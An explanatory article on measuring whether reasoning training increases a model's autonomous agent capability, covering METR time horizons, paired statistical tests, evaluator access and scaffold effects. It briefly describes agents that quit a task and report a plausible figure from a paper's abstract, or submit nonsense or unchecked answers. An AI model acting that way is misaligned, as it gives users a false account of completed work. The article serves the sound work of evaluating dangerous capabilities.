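# Judging whether a reasoning-trained model has gained autonomous capability over its base model

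## Reasoning models, their base models and tests of agents

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The model this training started from is its base model. OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first well-known example, and the research organisation Epoch AI found that it scored far higher than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Those tests require short answers, so they don't show whether the extra training also makes a model better at acting on its own, for instance by working at a computer for dozens of steps without human help. Researchers call that ability autonomous capability, and outside evaluators have tried to measure how much of it a reasoning model gains over its base model.

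The question usually comes up when someone has to decide whether earlier test results still hold for a model that has been trained further, or whether it must be tested again. Suppose testers find that a model cannot carry out a long task, such as breaking into a company's network, without a person guiding it. Six months later, the developer trains the same model further on mathematics and programming problems and wants to release the result.

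European rules leave open whether a reasoning-trained model needs new tests or can rely on those of its base model. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model with "systemic risk" on the market, but they need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a significant update to an existing model also triggers the full process. Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can be based on training compute, stage of development or inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers).

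A trigger set on training compute alone could easily miss reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A reasoning model's performance can also change after release, because users can often get better results by using more inference compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raised this issue when it gave one developer a score of 10% for how it accounts for later improvements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a developer releases a model widely without trying hard to bring out its abilities, a later technique may reveal that the safeguards were too weak all along.

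Retesting everything is the cautious choice, but it costs money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs with nine models, even though they used ready-made public tests.

### From pretraining to reasoning training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published its models and much of its method, pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

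Instruction training turns a base model into one that does what a user asks. The developer first collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates responses, a scoring method gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of response more likely. At this stage the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is V3-Base after instruction training.

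Reasoning training is mostly reinforcement learning too, but on problems whose answers a program can check. One problem in DeepSeek's paper asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model makes sixteen attempts at a problem like this, each with as much written working as fits within a generous limit, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Say a match earns 1 and a miss earns 0. (DeepSeek adds a reward for correct layout, which makes no difference here if every attempt earns it.) The algorithm then converts each reward rᵢ into an "advantage":

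Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the sixteen rewards) / standard deviation of the sixteen rewards

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the weight update makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The working isn't graded, but if attempts that stop to check a step tend to end in the right answer, checking becomes more common. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

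DeepSeek repeated this over 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, starting from V3-Base without any supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and that its answers grew steadily longer during training. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 also starts from V3-Base but went through more stages, including fine-tuning on written examples and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, so not all of its differences from V3-Base come from reasoning training.

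Engineers often use the term "base model" only for a pretrained model. In the wider sense, it means whatever model the reasoning training started from. R1's base model fits both meanings, but a developer can also start from a model that already follows instructions.

Training practice has changed since R1. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of attempts, rewards and updates, but the attempts may now include actions in an interactive environment as well as written reasoning. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example of a model whose reinforcement learning supports both. In such models, it is hard to separate training to reason from training to act.

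### What an agent does

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act in an environment, step by step, until it finishes or its budget runs out. The model only reads and writes text. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools and the control program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Kapoor and colleagues include a test called CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents have to reproduce the results of published computational research. A run on such a task might go as follows (the details are invented).

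The scaffold tells the model to run a paper's code and report the main method's accuracy, and gives it a list of available commands. The model replies with a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model opens the file of instructions, finds the name of a script and runs it. The script stops with an error because a software library is missing. The model installs the library and tries again, but the script stops at a different point because the current version of the library no longer contains a function the code needs. The model has to work out which older version was used for the paper, install it and start over. This time the script runs to the end and prints three accuracy figures. The model goes back to the paper to find out which figure belongs to the main method, writes it into an answer file and ends the run.

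Reasoning matters most here for working out the right version of the library and picking the right figure. Much of the rest is more mundane. A mistyped command fails however good the plan behind it. An agent that responds to the second error by repeatedly reinstalling the same library will use up its budget, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that agents, unlike plain text generation, can get trapped in loops. An agent might also quit at the first error and report a plausible number from the paper's abstract, which would be a failure even if the model had understood the paper perfectly.

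An agent can finish more tasks if it learns to recover from its mistakes. Suppose a task has twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes the run fail. The agent then finishes 0.95²⁰ of its runs, or about 36%. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective failure rate per step drops to 2.5% and it finishes about 60% of its runs, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. But a model could improve a great deal as an agent through persistence and repair alone, and could also become much better at mathematics without improving much as an agent. Evaluators who want a single measure of agent performance often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which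 an agent succeeds half the time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that tool use is partly a separate skill from reasoning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model on two different sets of examples. The first contained written solutions with some reasoning steps replaced by tool calls. The second contained complete, real runs with tools, including the analysis before a call, the checks during execution and the changes of plan after a failed attempt. On the 2025 edition of the same mathematics contest, the model trained on the patched solutions averaged under 4%, and the model trained on real runs averaged about 30%. The two sets may have differed in other ways, and solving contest problems is very different from reproducing a research paper. Still, the same starting model performed much better after training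 on real examples of tool use than on patched ones.

DeepSeek's own account of R1 supports this conclusion. The company lists tool use among the model's limitations: R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator to improve its answers. It also reports no huge improvement over V3 on software engineering tests. It explains that checking software engineering attempts takes a long time, which slows down reinforcement learning, so it had done relatively little of it on such tasks. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the mathematics contest but 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. R1 reached 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot, and DeepSeek attributes part of that rise to material added in a later round of fine-tuning, including code engineering data. A big gain on contest mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do as an agent, so an evaluator has to test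 it on agent tasks.

### Four possible comparisons

To measure a gain, an evaluator has to choose what to compare the reasoning model with. There are four candidates, and each comparison measures something different.

Comparing a reasoning model with its pretrained model, which for R1 is V3-Base, is meant to measure how much all of the training after pretraining has added. This is the cleanest comparison in theory, but it is awkward in practice because a pretrained model with no instruction training will often fail to follow the scaffold's directions at all. The reasoning model may then score much higher even if better reasoning accounts for little of the difference.

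Comparing a reasoning model with its instruction-trained sibling tests whether reasoning training produces a better agent than ordinary instruction training from the same starting point. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such siblings, since both were trained from V3-Base and both can follow instructions from a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues include both among their nine models.

An evaluator can compare a new model with the developer's previous release, such as o1 with GPT-4o, to learn what changes for the world when the new model replaces the old one. This comparison doesn't require knowing how the developer built either model, which helps because outsiders often can't be sure that one was built from the other.

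Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off measures how much a reasoning-trained model benefits from reasoning longer during use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows this comparison because its "extended thinking" is a setting, not a separate model. Kapoor and colleagues tested both this model and the later Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning. The comparison can't measure the effect of the training itself, because that training is present in the weights either way. If the training had improved both settings equally, switching reasoning off would make no difference, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the training had done nothing.

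Deciding whether old findings still apply depends mostly on comparing the new model with the one tested earlier, usually the previous release. If the new model does much better as an agent, the old findings are out of date, whatever the cause. Learning whether reasoning training produced the gain, and so whether to expect the same from the next model trained this way, requires a comparison with the sibling or the pretrained model.

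### Who runs the tests, and with what access

An evaluation is third-party when the people who run it are independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this independence as freedom from commercial and political influence, and proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Developers have an interest in the results of their own tests, since a bad result can delay a release. But more independence tends to mean less access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who relies only on the public product avoids those terms but learns less.

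Outsiders can do more to test a model if the developer has published its weights. With an open model such as R1, anyone with enough hardware can run it for as long as they like, examine its internals and train it further. DeepSeek has also published V3-Base and V3, so every model in that family is available for comparison.

Outside evaluators of a closed model depend on the access its developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model text and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access is full access, including to the model's internal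 activity. Outsiders are often restricted to black-box access, and they get little time. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while under the Code of Practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in a week, because they have no time to build a scaffold suited to the model or to repeat failed runs.

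Even black-box access can vary a lot in quality. A developer may supply versions of the model from different points in training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or the model's raw reasoning, which helps an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Versions from different points in training would be especially useful, because the difference between two of them comes only from the training in between. Without them, an outsider testing a closed reasoning model can normally compare it with the previous release, or with itself at a lower reasoning setting, but cannot access the pretrained model it was built from.

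Evaluators who test through an online service also have to check which model they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice or a change of name, and that services reselling access to many models may by default serve versions with different numerical precision under one name. These problems can affect open models too, unless the evaluator runs the published weights directly.

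## Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

An evaluator with access to both models still needs a scale for comparing them. The share of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on which tasks are in the test, and it means little to anyone who hasn't seen them. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon as a more intuitive measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the method and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

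METR built the method to follow that trend, in which the horizon grows from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A 50% error in one model's horizon hardly affects a trend over that range, but it matters much more for judging whether one model has improved on another by a third.

### Timing the tasks

The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning research problems, which take eight hours each. The other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions, are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a task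 of about an hour, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it.

METR timed people on most of these tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, mostly from paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas an ordinary average would be 75 minutes. METR estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no timed attempt.

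These lengths are rough. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. The payment scheme, for example, encouraged them to abandon a slow task and start another. But the failure rate on the longer tasks was often above half, so leaving out the failures probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are.

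The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A one-hour horizon is therefore closer to an hour's work by a capable newcomer than to an hour's work by someone who knows the project.

Most of this matters less for comparing two models than for estimating one model's absolute horizon. If METR has recorded a 40-minute task as taking an hour, the same error applies to both models.

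### From test runs to a horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had. (METR now uses six runs per task.) A program scores every run, and METR converts the score to a success or a failure. Many tasks have only a right or a wrong result. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a success threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

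The conversion discards some information, since an agent that falls just short on all eight runs gets the same result as one that makes no progress. With continuous scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is nearly two hours instead of just under one.

METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5. The lengths t come from the human attempts, while h and β come from the agent's results.

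The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)]

S is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. METR sorts tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight w of 1/√n so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate the result. For example, four crossword tasks get a weight of one half each, so together they count as two tasks.

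A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the choice of tasks has a large effect on the horizon.

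### How a real gain can go unnoticed

An invented example shows how small a difference in horizon can look in the raw results. Suppose a base model has a horizon of 30 minutes and its reasoning-trained version has one of 40 minutes. Both have a slope of 0.7, with natural logarithms. Their chances of success on a one-hour task are:

Base model: σ(0.7 × (ln 30 − ln 60)) = σ(−0.485) ≈ 38%

Reasoning model: σ(0.7 × (ln 40 − ln 60)) = σ(−0.284) ≈ 43%

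Now give each model one run on each of 100 one-hour tasks. The expected gap is about five successes. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is:

√(0.38 × 0.62/100 + 0.43 × 0.57/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The expected gap is smaller than the noise. In about one in four such tests, the reasoning model would do no better than the base model, even though its horizon is a third longer. The evaluator would need about 1,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

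No suite of timed tasks is close to that size. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025. Running each task more times reduces the effect of luck on the score, but 14 tasks still can't represent all the work that takes a person one to four hours.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite. The horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the model's results on a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just a result of the estimate's sensitivity to a few tasks.

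### Errors that two models share

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a three-level bootstrap, which builds new samples from the existing data to estimate how much the horizon would change with different tasks and runs. METR first draws task families at random, sometimes drawing the same family more than once, then draws tasks from each of those families and runs from each task. It fits the curve again to this new sample, records the horizon and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the confidence interval.

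All three levels are necessary. If METR redrew only the runs, the interval would reflect how much the agent's results vary on these particular tasks, but not how much they depend on which tasks were chosen. Redrawing individual tasks but not families would treat ten similar crosswords as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The resulting intervals are wide. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. In a separate January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, two models with horizons of 30 and 40 minutes would have heavily overlapping intervals. But overlap alone doesn't show that the models are equally good, because much of the error affects both in the same way.

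If the suite contains unusually easy tasks of around an hour, both models' measured horizons will be too long. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates across tasks, partly because long tasks are harder for every model. After they adjusted for task length and each model's ability, a correlation of 0.38 remained, so a task that is unexpectedly hard for one model tends to be hard for others too.

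The benefit of shared errors depends on how much the models share. Suppose each model's log horizon has a standard error of s, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the difference between the log horizons is then:

s · √(2(1 − ρ))

If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is exactly as uncertain as either horizon alone, and higher correlations make it less uncertain. At a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.55. A gain of one third would stand out only if the correlation exceeded 0.9. METR describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models, and advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

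A paired test makes use of the shared error by comparing the two models task by task. In the invented example, suppose that both models succeed on 30 of the 100 tasks and both fail on 49. Only the base model succeeds on another 8, and only the reasoning model succeeds on the remaining 13. The totals are still 38 and 43, but the 79 tasks with the same result for both models provide no evidence about which is better. The standard error now depends on the other 21:

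√(8 + 13 − (13 − 8)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The five-point gap could still easily be chance. But if the models agreed this often on a larger set of tasks, the evaluator would need fewer than half as many tasks to detect the gain. With several runs per task, the evaluator can apply the same idea using a paired t-test, subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each task and dividing the average difference by its standard error.

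METR used such a test when it moved its evaluations from one software platform to another. It ran five models on the same tasks on both platforms and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old one. This difference would not have been clear from the separate horizons. For o3, METR reports 94 minutes on the old platform (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on the new one (interval 39 to 150), so the intervals overlap widely. The same calculation works just as well for comparing two models in the same set-up.

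A simple paired t-test still treats tasks from the same family as independent. To avoid this, an evaluator can resample families, tasks and runs as METR does, estimate both models' horizons on the same resampled tasks each time, and record the ratio. The evaluator can't get this result by combining METR's published intervals, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model.

Shared errors also cancel less well when two models are far apart, because different tasks determine their horizons. After METR changed its suite in January 2026, the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The ratio between them grew from about 16 to about 59. A base model and its reasoning-trained version will usually be much closer than that, but an evaluator should still take both horizons from the same suite.

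### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. It comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.7, a 50% horizon of 30 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 4 minutes, and a 50% horizon of 40 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.5 minutes. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

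In principle, comparing the two could show what kind of improvement a model has made. If the 50% horizon stays at 30 minutes while the slope rises from 0.7 to 1, the 80% horizon grows from about 4 minutes to 7.5. The model still succeeds half the time on 30-minute tasks, but it has become more reliable on shorter ones. Reasoning training could plausibly have this effect if it taught a model to check its work.

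In practice, the 80% horizon isn't independent evidence, because only two numbers describe the entire curve. METR notes that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on tasks that it completes only 20% of the time. Better results on short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

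The fitting method heavily penalises a failure where the curve predicts almost certain success, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and make it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the measured horizon can be shorter, though METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Near that limit, a reasoning model that had only stopped making careless mistakes could appear to have a shorter horizon than its base model.

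METR also tried a version of the curve with the same slope for every model, and it predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative. With a common slope, though, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds nothing to the comparison. An evaluator learns more about whether a model has become more reliable from its success rates on shorter tasks.

Higher levels of reliability are even harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could look like zero.

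### Where the scale works poorly

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI systems, though outside that range METR's assumption is close to correct. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

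If a base model is in this flat region, a slight improvement could make the trained model's horizon many times longer than the base model's. The horizon is also hard to estimate there, because a small change in success rates can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots of how task difficulty varies with the time humans take.

METR's suite has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can complete and some it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its abilities end. METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, since none was longer than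 30 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." If two models are both above that limit, a small difference in horizon is almost no evidence of which is better. Both might complete nearly every task in the suite and still differ greatly on work that takes a person a month.

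METR has since added harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

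Programs score every task in METR's original suite, as they do the problems in reasoning training. METR acknowledges that developers can train on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating performance on real work. A reasoning model might therefore improve more on the suite than on open-ended jobs with no clear test of success.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark because its tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. The tasks are certainly tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear scoring or a changing environment, and the average task had only about three. Models did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict, but success rates had risen at a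 similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks. This is some evidence that the gains were not confined to the most artificial tasks. The comparison can't rule out a larger gap on real jobs, since no task in the suite had more than half of the 16 features.

### How GPT-4 and o1 failed

A horizon doesn't show why one agent gets further than another. To find out, Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and 32 failed runs by o1. They assigned each run to a single category:

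| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment of the task | 8 | 16 |
| Repetition of failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The biggest difference is in repeated actions, where an agent keeps running the same failing command. This accounts for more than a third of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's, a gap of about three standard errors. Premature abandonment was more common in o1, with 16 failures compared with 8 for GPT-4. This category covers runs in which the agent gave up and submitted nonsense, submitted an answer without checking it, or submitted one before reading all the relevant files. The difference here is only about two standard errors, so chance is a more plausible explanation.

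These figures are shares of each model's failures, not of its attempts, and o1 failed less often. GPT-4 1106 succeeded on about 30% of the HCAST tasks on average, and o1 on about 54%. If the sampled runs are typical of HCAST, repeated actions ended roughly 27% of all GPT-4's attempts and 3% of o1's. Premature abandonment ended about 18% of GPT-4's attempts and 23% of o1's, a much smaller increase than the doubling in the table. These rates are approximate because the samples are small, but they suggest that most of o1's advantage came from repeating actions less often, and that mistakes in reasoning declined only slightly, from about 14% of attempts to 10%.

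Comparing GPT-4 1106 with o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning training on o1's ability to recover from errors, because GPT-4 1106 is not o1's base model. OpenAI released o1 about a year later, and much else could have changed in the meantime. Kwa and colleagues observed that models had already become better at recovering from mistakes with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model released before o1, so at least some of the improvement probably came from other changes.

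The two sets of failures also came from different tasks. o1 succeeded on many of the easier tasks, so its failures were on harder ones, where an agent has more opportunity to give up or submit an unchecked answer. An agent that escapes a loop early in a run can also fail later for another reason, which moves the run to a different row of the table. The researchers can't tell whether o1 often abandoned tasks because they were harder or because of a peculiarity of the model.

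The agents also used different scaffolds. The o1 agent's scaffold generated several possible commands at each step and scored them before choosing one, which might by itself have helped prevent repetition.

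## Giving both models a fair test

GPT-4 1106 and o1 ran in different scaffolds, and differences in setup can distort any comparison of two models. A model may fail a task it could have done because the prompt is unclear, the tools are awkward or the scaffold cuts its replies short. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model shows what it can do. Evaluators have to elicit both the reasoning model and its base model to compare them, and there is no perfectly fair way to do it. An identical scaffold may suit one model better than the other, but if evaluators tune a scaffold to each model, one may get more or better tuning.

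### One shared scaffold or one for each model

With a shared scaffold, both models get the same prompts, tools and limits, so any difference in their scores that isn't due to chance comes from the models. But the result may hold only for that scaffold. For example, an evaluator might pick one written for ordinary instruction-trained models, which asks for a short plan before every command and allows 1,000 tokens per reply. The plan may help the base model, while the limit cuts off the reasoning model before it finishes thinking. The measured gain would then be smaller than what people get with a more suitable scaffold.

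With separate scaffolds, the evaluator compares the best performance they could get from each model. This is closer to how people use models, and it better addresses the safety question of what a determined user could get out of each one. But software developers may have spent a year adapting their tools to the base model, while outside evaluators sometimes get about a week with the new one. Evaluators can reduce the imbalance by spending the same number of hours and practice runs on each model, with practice tasks that aren't in the test, and by finalizing both scaffolds before the test begins. Even then, the same effort may bring one model closer to its best than the other.

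Changing the scaffold can easily affect a score more than changing the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. An evaluator who tested a base model in the first scaffold and its successor in the second could report a gain of nearly ten points even if the models were equally good.

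Across their nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that some scaffolds suit particular models. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. They also compared a general scaffold, set up the same way for every test, with scaffolds written for one test. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in open-source software. Most of the scores came from single runs, so luck may have affected the outcome of some comparisons, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

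A general scaffold that lowers both models' scores equally does little harm to a comparison. The trouble starts when the two models respond differently to a change of scaffold, as in this invented example:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Better of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Reasoning model | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 10 | 1 | 4 |

An evaluator using only scaffold A would report a large gain, and one using only scaffold B would report almost none. Comparing each model in its better scaffold gives a gain of four points. Testing both models in both scaffolds takes twice as many runs as testing them in one, but it shows that the size of the gain depends on the scaffold.

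This kind of interaction occurs in real tests, though it is hard to predict. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) committed in advance to the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. But on the harder questions of GAIA, a test that combines web search with reasoning, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and its score moved by as much as 28 points. If reasoning training has a similar effect, a simple shared scaffold will understate the gain. However, this was one independent researcher's experiment, and the pattern did not hold on the easier questions.

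Small tests can also make scaffold effects look larger than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three. But the test had only 15 tasks, and when the experimenters reran one model without changing anything, its score rose by two tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, with three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. A tight token budget could therefore lower Kimi K3's score more in the first scaffold, where it would run out sooner.

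### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

The usual remedy for a noisy comparison is to add tasks, but this doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much it can help, mostly using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define reliability as the squared correlation between models' measured scores and the scores they would average over all similar tasks and scaffolds. With n tasks and k scaffolds, it is:

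R = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(n·k))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models doing especially well on some tasks, S is the variance from some models doing especially well with some scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks n grows, T/n and E/(n·k) shrink towards zero, but S/k stays the same, so reliability can't rise above M/(M + S/k). If S is half as large as M, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one scaffold or 0.89 with four, however many tasks the evaluator runs.

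On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. For ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, it was at least 0.935. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that one complete agent beats another without knowing whether the model explains the difference. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

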